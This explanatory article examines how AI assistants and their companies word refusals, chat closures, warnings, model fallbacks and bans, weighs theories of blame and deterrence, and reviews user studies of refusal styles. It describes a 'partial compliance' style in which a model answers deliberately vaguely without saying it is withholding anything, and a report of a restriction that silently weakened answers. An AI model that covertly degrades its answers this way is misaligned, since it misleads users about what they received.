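# Punitive and neutral framing when an AI system ends or restricts an interaction

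## What a user can be told when an AI system stops

The companies that run AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude limit what people can do with them. An assistant may decline a request or end a conversation, and the company may switch off a feature or close an account. Each of these steps is a restriction, and nearly every restriction comes with a message to the user, which may be a sentence from the assistant, a notice on the screen, or an email.

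Punitive framing blames or condemns the user, or presents the restriction as something the user deserved. Neutral framing states the limit, and where useful the conduct and the rule, without judging the user. Choosing between them is hard because the recipients differ so much. Some have abused the assistant, some have asked for something dangerous, and some did neither and set off an automated check by accident.

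### Five restrictions, roughly in order of severity

The mildest way an AI system stops is a refusal, in which the assistant declines one request and the conversation continues. The model usually writes the refusal. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for a brief explanation followed by whatever safe help the model could still give (OpenAI, 2025). If the user had openly stated an illicit purpose, a plain "Sorry, I can't help with [X]" was enough. A refusal that gives no reason is a bare refusal.

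Sometimes a classifier blocks an answer that the model would have given. Companies run classifiers in addition to the model, and Anthropic describes them as smaller automated AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs. According to Anthropic's developer guide, a developer who builds an app on Claude receives the stop reason "refusal" whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer, and a separate field shows which classifier acted. The developer decides what the app's user then reads.

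A warning does not yet restrict the user's access, but it concerns the user's record and not just one request. The company sends it, often by email. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* calls it "a notice, not an immediate suspension", says that continued violations may lead to permanent deactivation, and directs the user to an appeal link. Anthropic warns people when it believes their prompts break its rules. For business customers, it looks at violations across the whole account, so the person who receives the warning may not have written any of the prompts that broke the rules.

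Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes a feature that lets the two models end a chat themselves, either as a last resort after several attempts at redirection have failed or when the user asks. Once the model ends a chat, the interface blocks the user from sending more messages in it. The user can still start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message to branch off from the closed one.

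A company can also keep the conversation open but limit a feature or substitute a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when a classifier flags certain requests to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, such as those for penetration testing, the system reruns them on a less capable model. The interface shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected until the user switches back.

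A system can restrict a user this way without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one restriction on Claude Fable 5 weakened the model's answers without any visible sign, while its cybersecurity and biology restrictions notified users. Critics held that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell them that it won't. Anthropic now promises a visible notice whenever Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 falls back to a weaker model.

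The most severe step is to suspend or permanently close the account, and in that case the message comes from the company. Anthropic reserves the right in its *Usage Policy* to "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". A banned Claude user can still log in to appeal, delete the account or export data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

This order is only approximate, because how much a person loses depends on what they were doing. Someone whose nearly empty chat is closed loses a few seconds, but a biologist who has to finish a project on a weaker model may lose a good deal more, even though no chat was closed.

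### Severity and framing

The severity of a restriction, meaning what it takes from the user and for how long, can vary independently of its framing, meaning how it is worded. A company could permanently close an account with a neutral message: "We have closed this account permanently because it sent bulk spam. You can download your data and appeal below." It could also send a first warning, which removes nothing, in punitive words: "People like you ruin this service for everyone."

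Interpreting the evidence requires separating a restriction's tone from its severity. Suppose a platform replaces angry one-week bans with polite one-day bans and sees fewer repeat offences. Either the politeness or the shorter ban may have caused the drop, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which.

Even with severity held fixed, "framing" covers several things at once. The 2025 Model Spec contains a pair of replies to a user who wants a graphic sex scene. The approved reply opens "Sorry, I can't write explicit sexual content" and offers a toned-down version. The rejected one is "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that", which OpenAI marks as a tone that might come off as judgmental. Both turn down the same request. But "can't" has become "won't", a named category has become "content like that", and the offer of an alternative has gone. If users preferred the first reply, nobody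 could tell which of these changes they liked. (OpenAI has since revised the document, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance, so the examples show the company's thinking as of 2025.)

### Five choices inside a message

It helps to split framing into five smaller choices.

The writer first has to decide whether to place the fault with the person ("you are abusive"), the act ("these messages contained insults"), the rule ("we do not allow this") or the system ("an automated check stopped this request"). Blaming the system is sometimes the most accurate option, though it can sound evasive. Anthropic states in its Usage Policy that running into a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A message can also blame the person without harsh words. In another example from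 the Model Spec, a user wants content that makes a competitor look bad, and the rejected reply declines to help with "spreading negative or false information", although the user had not proposed to lie.

An assistant can attribute fault to a user without condemning them. "You called the assistant an idiot" only states what the user did, whereas "your language was disgusting" also judges it. An assistant can also reprimand a user in gentle language. In a third Model Spec example, a user asks for racist jokes, and the assistant answers "I can't in good conscience condone racism" and goes on to recommend kindness. OpenAI labels that reply "definitely judgmental and preachy".

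Then there is the reason. A message can omit it, name the conduct, name the rule, or do both.

The fourth choice is what to tell users about their remaining options. Hard disengagement, at one end of the range, is an unconditional statement that the assistant will not continue, with no way to resume. Soft withdrawal leaves the user a way to continue, for example by pausing the task and offering to resume it. Framing and severity are easiest to confuse here, because the restriction determines which options exist, but a message that omits them can make it seem more severe than it is. If a notice on a closed chat didn't mention that the user could open a new one with a single click, many people would reasonably conclude that the company had blocked them from the service.

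Last comes warmth, which can accompany anything, including blame: "I care about you, and it hurts to see you behave like this."

Only the first two choices decide whether a message is punitive, and the other three are independent of that. A company can condemn a user at length while quoting the exact rule and attaching an appeal form, or it can send a message that blames no one and leaves the user with no idea what happened.

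### One closed chat, four messages

A user asks an assistant for a script that merges two spreadsheets. The script crashes, and so do the second and third versions. The user calls the assistant a useless idiot and continues in that vein for a dozen messages, while the assistant keeps asking for the error text. The system then closes the chat. The user can open a new one straight away and can still copy the code from the old one. All of this stays fixed, and only the closing message changes:

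- Punitive: "You have been abusive, and that is unacceptable. You have lost the right to continue this conversation."
- Neutral with a reason: "This chat has ended. Your last twelve messages insulted the assistant, and our rules do not allow repeated insults. You can start a new chat now, and you can still copy the code from this one."
- Caring: "I'm sorry the script kept failing. Three crashes in a row would wear anyone down. I'm going to stop here, and you're welcome to start a new chat whenever you feel ready."
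- Bare: "This chat has ended."

| Choice | Punitive | Neutral with a reason | Caring | Bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the fault lies | The person | The act, under a rule | The system, for the failed script | Nowhere |
| Is the conduct condemned? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Is there a reason for the closure? | Partly: "abusive", with no act or rule | Yes, conduct and rule | No | No |
| What the user can still do | Omitted | New chat, copy the code | New chat | Omitted |
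| Warmth | Hostile | Plain | Warm | Flat |

The punitive message is misleading as well as harsh, since a user who has "lost the right" to continue can start a new chat within seconds. The caring message never mentions the insults, so a user could think the assistant gave up because the spreadsheets were too difficult. "Whenever you feel ready" may also strike some people as condescending. A writer can also combine messages. For example, the apology for the failed script is true and could open the neutral version with no other changes.

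Of the four messages, the neutral one contains the most information about what the user did, although neutral wording is easy to mistake for vague wording. It includes the number of insulting messages and the rule that applies, but no description of the user. A useful test is whether the recipient could check the sentence against the transcript. They could count twelve insulting messages there, but could not confirm a judgment such as "unacceptable".

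The rules cited in these notices are often written in condemning language. Anthropic's Usage Policy, for example, prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A writer who copies that phrase into a closing message also passes judgment on the user, perhaps without meaning to. The writer can cite the same prohibition without calling anyone cruel by referring to "our rule on how people treat the assistant".

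Who the speaker is also affects how a message reads. In an interface notice, "Your last twelve messages insulted the assistant" reads as a record, but the same facts read as a personal complaint if the model writes "you insulted me twelve times".

### Three kinds of recipient

The spreadsheet user is the first kind of recipient, the abusive user. The second is the risky user, whose request or state of mind suggests possible harm to themselves or others. The third is the wrongly flagged user, whom a company has restricted for abuse or risk although they were neither abusive nor dangerous.

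Users with harmless and harmful purposes can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. That person could be preparing a Fourth of July show, working on a school project or building explosives. Companies also knowingly accept some mistakes. Anthropic says it sets its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, to leave a margin of safety. The checks on Opus 5 cover files, web search results and the assistant's stored memory as well as the user's messages, and Anthropic acknowledges that text the user never typed can trigger them. Account bans can also be mistaken. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that 42,000 bans were overturned on appeal in the first half of the year.

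One message must often serve all three kinds of user because, when the wording has to be chosen, the system has only a flag, perhaps with a category attached, and no information about the motive behind the request. If a system could identify wrongly flagged users well enough to send them a separate message, it would have had no reason to restrict them. A model that writes its own closing message can adapt it to the conversation, but if the model has misread the conversation, the message will repeat the error.

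If the spreadsheet user had mixed insults with remarks about not wanting to live, closing the chat would be a mistake, because kinder wording would not make up for too severe a response. Anthropic directs Claude not to end conversations where someone may be at imminent risk.

Wording can help a wrongly flagged user more. Suppose someone else, testing a comment filter, pastes in a dozen abusive comments as samples, and the system mistakes them for insults aimed at the assistant. The punitive message is now false and offensive. The neutral message is also false, because the tester insulted nobody, but it at least lets them see what went wrong. A small change makes it accurate for both the tester and the angry spreadsheet user: "An automated check found repeated insults in your last twelve messages." The drawback is that the angry user can now argue about the reliability of the check instead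 of about what they wrote.

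## What theories of blame, fairness and deterrence predict

Theories of how people respond to a rebuke predate chatbots and come from research on conversation, persuasion, courts and crime, so applying them to an AI assistant's closing message requires inference. In the earlier example, the spreadsheet user's chat closed after three crashes and a dozen insults. The theories make conflicting predictions about whether the punitive message or the neutral one with a reason would make this user less likely to repeat the insults.

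### Face and politeness

In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman used "face" to mean the social value a person claims through the part they play in an encounter. He argued that face lasts only as long as other people go along with the part. When somebody damages it, the repair usually takes four moves: someone challenges the offence, the offender offers an excuse or an apology, the offended party accepts, and the offender gives thanks.

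If the offender ignores the challenge and carries on, the challenger looks like a bluffer. Goffman describes retaliating and leaving "in a visible huff" as classic responses. Either one saves the challenger's face but usually does serious harm to everyone involved.

Ending an interaction with a punitive message is like leaving in a visible huff. Goffman's account explains why an insulted person would do this, but it's doubtful that an assistant has any face to save, and without that the message has only drawbacks. One is that it implies a motive. Goffman separates offences that people commit innocently, out of malice, or as a by-product of some other action. "You have been abusive" suggests malice, and the user can't reply to mention the three crashes. Goffman also notes that people who have to leave a conversation early often announce it beforehand so that nobody takes offence. By that reasoning,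 a warning two or three messages before the closure might protect the user's face better than any wording of the closure itself.

eLanguages' *Social interaction and face* explains that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson drew on a wide range of languages and cultures to turn Goffman's idea into a general theory of politeness. They divided face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. An act that damages either is a face threat. Closing a chat threatens the user's negative face however politely the company words it. A punitive message also threatens positive face because it criticizes the user.

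Brown and Levinson estimated the weight of a face threat with a simple sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in their culture. The higher the sum of the three, the more the speaker should soften the act. R is higher for closing an account than for refusing a request, so more severe restrictions need more softening. P is harder to determine, because the user is a customer who can leave, but the company can close the account.

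Softened refusals follow a pattern. In an example from CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, a boss asks an employee to stay late. The employee says they would really like to but can't, apologises, and mentions having plans. The willingness and the apology show that the boss's wishes matter, and the reason attributes the refusal to the employee's plans rather than their opinion of the boss. Offering an alternative ("I could come in early tomorrow") would partly make up for the refusal. CARLA also lists stating a principle as a way to refuse. "Our rules do not allow repeated insults" does this, and it softens the refusal because a rule applies to everybody.

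Politeness theory mainly explains what speakers choose to say. Predicting re-offence also requires a claim about how listeners react. Goffman makes one in passing when he says that people protect each other's face partly because those who lose it may turn hostile.

### Reactance

*Freedom and Reactance to Autonomy Threat* gives the two assumptions of Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance: people believe they are free to do certain things, and when something threatens or removes one of those freedoms, they are often motivated to get it back. This can happen even when they didn't much want to use the freedom. The most direct way to restore it is to do the forbidden thing.

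Brehm treated reactance as an inner state that researchers couldn't measure directly. In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a way to measure it, using messages that urged people to floss or drink less. They recorded readers' anger and their thoughts about the message, and concluded that reactance is anger and negative thoughts so closely combined that they act as one response.

Both closing messages should cause some reactance because the chat is over either way, but the punitive one should cause more. "You have lost the right to continue" explicitly tells the user they have lost a freedom, which they can restore by opening a new chat and typing the same insults. The neutral message mentions the option of opening a new chat, which gives the user a way to regain that freedom without breaking a rule.

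Dillard and Shen's account also suggests a weakness in the caring message. Its warmth may reduce anger, but if it gives no reason, the user has to guess one, and an annoyed user is unlikely to guess a charitable one.

People feel reactance only when they lose a freedom they thought they had. Many people who would never insult a waiter probably believe they may say what they like to software, so a rule against insulting the assistant takes a freedom away from them. They might react less if they knew the rule before they broke it, which is a reason to warn users early, whatever the tone of the warning.

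### Procedural justice

People also care how an authority reached its decision, even when it goes against them. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divides procedural justice into fair decision-making and fair treatment. Fair decision-making consists of voice, which is the chance to give one's own side, and neutrality, which means deciding on the facts by rules that apply to everyone. Fair treatment consists of respect for people's dignity and trust that the authority's motives are decent.

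People who find an authority fair on these points come to see it as legitimate, meaning that they think it is entitled to make rules and feel some obligation to follow them. They then follow the rules voluntarily. The predicted effect should therefore last when nobody is watching and show up most clearly in whether users accept the rule.

Tyler's neutrality is different from neutral framing. A company could announce an arbitrary ban in neutral words, and a judge can scold a defendant after an impartial trial. The neutral closing message leaves out the disrespect and lets the user see that the decision had a basis, because it includes the count of insults and the rule. But it gives the user no voice, since nobody can reply in a closed chat. Better wording won't fix that, though an appeal link might.

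*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* finds that the legitimacy of courts depends more on whether people think judges are trustworthy and concerned about them than on whether they think courts let people give their side and decide impartially. If users judge AI companies the same way, an accurate but cold notice lacks what matters most for legitimacy, and adding an apology for the broken script would improve the neutral message. However, the finding is about the public's view of courts, and someone whose chat has just been closed may judge differently.

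### Deterrence

Deterrence theorists assume that offenders weigh the negative consequences of their actions. They distinguish between a punishment's certainty, severity and speed. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters far more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Penalties rise sharply at 18 in Florida, when offenders move from juvenile to adult courts, but David Lee and Justin McCrary found no statistically significant drop in offending at that age. Randi Hjalmarsson found that when young men legally became adults, their estimates of their chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing. Severity did have some effect in California, where arrest rates were about 20% lower among people whose next serious conviction would be their third "strike" and bring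 a sentence of 25 years or more. A short jail term worked well in a randomised trial on unpaid fines, in which people who didn't pay were very likely to be jailed.

Nagin's explanation for the importance of certainty is that much of the cost of crime comes from other people. Friends and family disapprove, and the offender loses standing, as soon as an arrest becomes known. The expected cost of an offence is then roughly

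p × (F + C)

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the formal punishment and C is the censure. Suppose p is 10%, F counts as 1 and C as 4. The expected cost is 0.5. Doubling the punishment raises it only to 0.6, while doubling the chance of being caught raises it to 1.

In a private chat, C is close to zero because no friend or relative finds out. F is also small if the user can start again at once, and Nagin warns that certainty deters only when something unpleasant follows. That leaves p, the chance of detection. The wording can't change the real chance, but it can change the user's estimate. "Your last twelve messages insulted the assistant" shows that the system detected each insult, while "You have been abusive" is less specific. On this theory, detail should matter much more than tone. Even then, the effect may be small. A review of perceptual deterrence from NSI describes deterrence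 effects as typically weak and cites a 1993 study of drug laws in which differences in people's risk estimates explained only about five percent of the variance.

### The case for blame

If censure is what makes being caught so unpleasant, a company that removes all censure from its messages also removes what deters people. That is a serious argument for blame, and the philosopher Joel Feinberg provided another in 1965 when he asked what separates a punishment from a mere penalty such as a parking ticket. Both take something from the offender, but punishment also expresses resentment and indignation, according to a summary of Feinberg's view in course notes from Pomona College. *Punishment as Language* describes a family of theories built on this idea, in which punishment is a kind of language that conveys society's condemnation of the crime.

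Under Feinberg's distinction between punishments and penalties, the neutral closing message is like a parking ticket, a penalty that doesn't express condemnation. A user could read it, conclude that the only consequence of twelve insults is having to click once, and consider that a fair exchange.

Feinberg thought condemnation served purposes that a penalty alone could not, and two of Feinberg's examples apply well to AI systems. Texas law at the time treated a husband's killing of his wife's lover as justified, and Feinberg observed that a state which declines to punish such a killing appears to approve of it. A statute also loses its meaning if nobody enforces it. If a user asks an assistant for messages to torment a classmate and it replies "I can't help with that", it gives the same answer it would give to a request that exceeded a length limit. The reply doesn't acknowledge that the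 classmate has been wronged, or nearly so. Respect for the user is another argument for condemnation, because telling someone plainly that they did wrong treats them as a person who can answer for their actions, whereas a carefully bland notice treats them as a problem to manage.

This argument is strongest against the bare message and the caring message, neither of which mentions the insults. It's weaker against a neutral message that names the conduct and the rule, because that already shows the company doesn't accept the conduct. Feinberg might answer that a parking ticket also names a rule, without condemning the driver. The disagreement is then about whether the user has to feel condemned or only has to know what isn't allowed. Feinberg's thesis doesn't settle that, because it describes what punishment is and makes no claim about how offenders behave afterwards.

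Condemnation also needs an audience. The most hardened offenders are the least likely to listen, and a private chat is a poor place to reassure everyone else. A company could instead condemn cruelty in its published rules and keep individual notices plain.

The criminologist John Braithwaite describes a form of blame, reintegrative shaming, that avoids some of these problems. In *Shame and pride management*, he writes that it expresses disapproval while letting people believe "they are good people who have done a bad act". The opposite is stigmatisation, which marks the person as bad. In his theory, stigmatisation makes crime worse, partly because outcasts find company among other offenders. A reintegrative closing message might read: "Twelve insults in a row is not an acceptable way to use the assistant. You were making good progress on the script before that, and you're welcome to pick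 it up again in a new chat." This message isn't neutral, because it judges the conduct, but it doesn't mark the user as a bad person.

In *Reintegrative shaming*, Edelman and Harris present the theory as predicting lower rates of offending in societies whose censure is reintegrative. They describe it as covering the many ways a society expresses disapproval, well beyond official penalties, and one notice on a screen is a very small part of that.

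### When sanctions increase offending

Lawrence Sherman, another criminologist, began from the observation that the same sanction reduces offending in some people, increases it in others and has no effect on the rest. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, explains the increase by defiance. It occurs under four conditions:

- the offender thinks the sanction is unfair, because it is undeserved or excessive or because the person imposing it was disrespectful;
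- the offender has weak ties to whoever imposes it, or to the community that person represents;
- the offender feels that the sanction rejects them as a person and doesn't just condemn the act;
- the offender refuses to acknowledge the shame it causes.

The shame then turns into defiant pride, and offending increases. Someone who finds the sanction fair, has strong ties and accepts the shame is more likely to stop. When these forces cancel out, the sanction has no effect on offending.

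Wording directly affects two of the conditions for defiance, perceived unfairness and rejection. A punitive message makes the restriction seem less fair and more like a rejection of the user, whose ties to a software company are usually weak already. A wrongly flagged user has been treated unfairly whatever the tone of the message, and so may be closer to defiance than the person who typed the insults.

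Under defiance theory, blame could still work on a loyal user who knows they behaved badly, because they could take a stern message seriously. Braithwaite (2018), however, judges that defiance outweighs deterrence for most values of the relevant variables, and would try deterrence only after more promising strategies have failed. For an assistant, that suggests starting with redirection and a plain warning, and using anything harsher only if those fail.

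### When the speaker is a machine

Most of these theories assume that the listener cares what the speaker thinks. Shame in Braithwaite's theory depends on close-knit communities, and the censure Nagin describes comes from friends and family. A user who regards the assistant as a tool may feel no shame when it condemns them. They may also find it absurd or insulting to be judged by a program, in which case blame loses the company goodwill and achieves nothing. A reproach or an abrupt goodbye could deeply hurt somebody who talks to an assistant every night and feels close to it.

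Goffman assumes in his account of the cycle of repair that both parties will have to live with the outcome. He notes that people can bear a humiliation more easily in front of someone they won't deal with again. If a new chat begins with no memory of the old one, the user has little reason to apologise and nobody to accept the apology.

Trust in the authority's motives is another weak point, since users may doubt that a program has motives. They could instead judge the company's motives, which is another reason it matters whether the message appears as a notice or as the assistant's own words. Feinberg's view has a similar difficulty, because an automated check can trigger a stock reprimand without anyone feeling indignant. A defender could reply that a court's sentence is also a convention and condemns the crime whether or not the judge is angry.

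Reactance theory probably carries over best from human speakers to AI systems, because Brehm's two assumptions involve only a freedom and a threat to it, and both are present when a system closes a chat. Software can strengthen deterrence by checking every message, which raises the chance of detection, but deterrence is weaker when users can easily escape the consequence by opening a new chat or a second account.

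### Rival predictions

Experiments with machines that respond to abuse and field studies of platform bans test parts of these theories. Measuring only re-offence can mislead, because users who leave in anger commit no further offences on that service, so a message that drives people away can look like a successful deterrent. A useful test would also record who left and whether those who stayed think the rule is reasonable.

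The table gives the expected effect of the punitive message compared with the neutral one that includes a reason. The entries on leaving are the most speculative, because most of these theories concern people who can't easily switch to another legal system.

| Theory | Re-offence | Leaving the service | Acceptance of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and politeness | Higher, if lost face turns into hostility | Higher, as a way to avoid further embarrassment | Lower |
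| Reactance | Higher, often as the same act in a new chat | Higher, especially if a rival service permits the act | Lower, because the user argues with the message |
| Procedural justice | Higher over time | Higher | Lower, and the clearest difference of the three |
| Deterrence | Little difference from tone; slightly higher if the blame replaces specific detail | Little difference | No prediction, since a deterred user need not agree |
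| Feinberg's expressive view | Lower, if the user takes the condemnation seriously | No clear prediction | Higher, because the rule reads as a moral one |
| Reintegrative shaming | Higher if the message condemns the person, lower if it condemns only the act | Higher if it condemns the person, lower if it welcomes the user back | Higher only if the user keeps their standing |
| Defiance | Higher for users who have weak ties and feel unfairly treated; lower for loyal users who accept the shame | Higher among users with weak ties | Lower where the sanction seems unfair |

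## Experiments on how refusals are worded

Experiments on chatbot refusals usually ask people to rate a reply or choose between two. They can't test the predictions about re-offending, because nobody recorded what participants did next. They do show which parts of a refusal annoy people, and that it matters a great deal how much the refusal tells the user.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early paper that later researchers built on, compared four styles of denial: a bare refusal, a factual denial, a diverting one that steered the user towards something else, and an opinionated one that criticised the request. One study covered tasks the model was unable to do, and another covered requests that policy ruled out. Participants found the bare refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally liked the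 diverting style.

The opinionated denial did not come last, though it should have if blame were the main thing that upsets people. People may mind criticism less than silence. But criticism of a request also tells the user why the model refused it, and that reason may have made up for the criticism. A comparison of whole styles can't separate these two explanations.

### Reasons, alternatives and vague answers

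Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three styles from Wester's study and added two more. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person used four chatbots and made two requests to each, which produced 3,840 ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written all the replies in advance, in five styles:

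- Direct refusal, such as "I can't answer that."
- Explained refusal, which adds a reason, for example that the information could enable harmful activities.
- Redirection, which declines the specifics and offers resources on a safer, related topic.
- Partial compliance, which makes general remarks about the topic but is deliberately vague and never mentions that it is withholding anything.
- Full compliance, which answers the question.

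Every participant saw each kind of refusal once, and the other four replies complied fully. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale, calculated from the published regression. Higher scores are better in every column except frustration.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Would use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
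| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

Explained refusals scored 1.53 points higher than direct ones on transparency but only 0.77 points higher on satisfaction. This is roughly what procedural justice theory would predict, because a reason makes the decision look fairer but the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

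Among the refusals, participants responded best to partial compliance, probably because many didn't recognize it as a refusal. When Zheng and colleagues asked how far the chatbot had complied, participants rated partial compliance only 1.34 points below a full answer, compared with 4.18 points below for direct refusal. They also rated it as slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it was the only refusal that hid that the model was holding something back. However, reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models, often ranked it last among the refusals.

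Partial compliance did best because it gave people more of what they wanted and avoided the word "can't", so its success is weak evidence about the effect of tone. Partial compliance, such as answering a chemistry question vaguely, also has no obvious equivalent for more severe restrictions like closing an account.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of the effect of a reason on its own, because it changed only one clause. In the study, 599 people in the United States saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, each with an AI response. Some responses were correct, some were hallucinations (plausible but false), and none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. Half of the groups with refusals saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", or the same sentence with "I am". The other half also saw a reason,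 either "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

When there were two refusals, giving the reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

People may forgive an occasional refusal if it comes with a reason but lose patience with a system that keeps refusing. Alternatively, repetition may have made the reasons look like boilerplate, since people who saw four refusals saw each of the two stock reasons twice. Testing the second explanation would require four refusals with four specific reasons. For companies, the first explanation suggests refusing less often, and the second suggests writing better reasons.

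Even where the explanation helped, it only partly offset the drop in satisfaction from refusals. People who saw two explained refusals rated their satisfaction with their 18 answers at 3.21 on average, compared with 3.38 among people who saw no refusals.

### Why the user's motive hardly mattered

Zheng and colleagues also assigned every participant a benign or malicious motive for each request. One request was for classic jokes, with the participant cast as either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for material that could offend particular groups. Another was for a way to make fire without matches, either for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime.

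The motive made almost no difference to the average ratings. The style of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, and the motive for about 0.04%.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to expectations. In a separate analysis, the best predictor of every rating was whether the reply matched what the participant thought the chatbot should share. This explanation is partly circular, because participants judged the match in the same survey as their satisfaction, and annoyance at a reply may well lead a person to say it fell short of expectations.

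A simpler explanation is that participants could reasonably have thought the chatbot should answer these requests whatever the user's motive. The researchers deliberately chose questions that look innocent, such as "How do vaccines work?", and screened every reply for harmful content. In the malicious version of the vaccine question, the participant was writing a speech that falsely claimed vaccines were harmful, and an accurate account of how vaccines work wouldn't help much with that. A request that looks dangerous in itself might give a different result.

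The motives were also pretend. Participants earned $12 an hour to imagine wanting, for example, to cover up a crime or get into an ex-partner's phone, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in character. Someone who really wanted to do these things would have more to lose from a refusal.

The near-zero average also hides a difference between the two groups. Zheng and colleagues concluded that refusals provoked people with malicious motives more than people with benign ones. Their regression doesn't support this. It includes a term for whether the chatbot had treated the right person as suspect, but the motive and the reply together already determine the value of that term, so the regression can't separate the three effects. Adding the coefficients back together gives the average satisfaction of each group, and these averages point the other way:

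| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.8 | 2.4 |

People with a good reason for asking understandably resented an open refusal more than people without one. Adding an explanation helped both groups by about three quarters of a point and left the gap between them almost unchanged. A wrongly flagged user may therefore welcome an explanation as much as anyone else and still be angrier than the person the rule was meant for.

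### Refusals on ethical grounds

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-prompt comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which are based on safety, legality or propriety, from technical refusals, which are based on something the model can't do.

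Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave a normal answer, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals 4%. After allowing for which models were competing, the length of the answers and how closely they followed the prompt, Pasch estimated that a technical refusal cut the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical one by 37.

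Pasch categorises refusals by the model's reason for refusing and ignores their tone, so the results don't establish that people dislike being lectured. Pasch suggests that people may find ethical refusals patronising, but the example given of one is a reply to someone who asks how to hack a computer: "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." This reply apologises and refuses without lecturing or blaming the user.

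The two kinds of refusal also follow different kinds of questions. In a typical technical refusal, a user asks for the current gold price and the model says it has no live data, which the user can accept as a limit of the software. A user who is refused an answer about hacking probably suspects that the model could answer but won't. Some of the 16-point difference between the two penalties may therefore come from users being denied something the model could have provided, which they would dislike however politely it refused.

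Pasch found that presentation made a difference for ethical refusals. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a 9-point higher chance of winning, and following the content of the prompt more closely with a 1.6-point higher chance. For technical refusals, length made no significant difference. Length is a crude measure, because the extra sentences could contain a reason, an alternative or moralizing.

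People were also a little more tolerant of refusals when the request was clearly unacceptable. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, flagged only 30% of the prompts that were refused on ethical grounds. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it hadn't. For prompts about illegal activity, they won 15% of the time. This fits the idea that people judge a restriction partly by whether they deserved it.

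Votes of this kind may also help predict whether users leave. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, built a statistical model of votes on the same site, now called LMArena, to analyse how moderation policies affect the market shares of competing AI models. However, voting takes little effort, and someone who prefers a rival's answer once may not bother to switch services.

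### Testing blame by itself

An experiment on blame would have to vary only the condemnation in a refusal. The opinionated style in Wester's study comes closest so far, but it changed the information as well as the criticism.

The features such an experiment would vary are easy to find in real refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful prompts and coded the wording of the refusals. About 70% of the refusals gave ethical reasons, 23% gave no reason, and only 6% cited the model's own rules. Li and colleagues separately coded whether each refusal called the request wrong, whether it apologised, and whether it offered an alternative. They didn't measure how users reacted to any of these features.

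Experiments need to separate features such as apology and blame because models mix them. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to moralise despite their apologetic openings. An experiment that compared apologetic refusals with blunt ones could therefore include blame in both conditions.

An experiment could test different refusals to a user who asks how to read the messages on someone else's phone. One group of participants would read "I can't help with reading someone else's messages without their permission. I can explain how to recover messages from your own phone." A second group would see the same reply with "That would be a serious violation of their privacy" between the two sentences, and a third would see "You should be ashamed of asking" there instead. The first reply condemns nothing,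 the second condemns the act, and the third condemns the person. Because the added sentences also make the second and third replies longer, a careful experiment would add a neutral sentence of similar length to the first.

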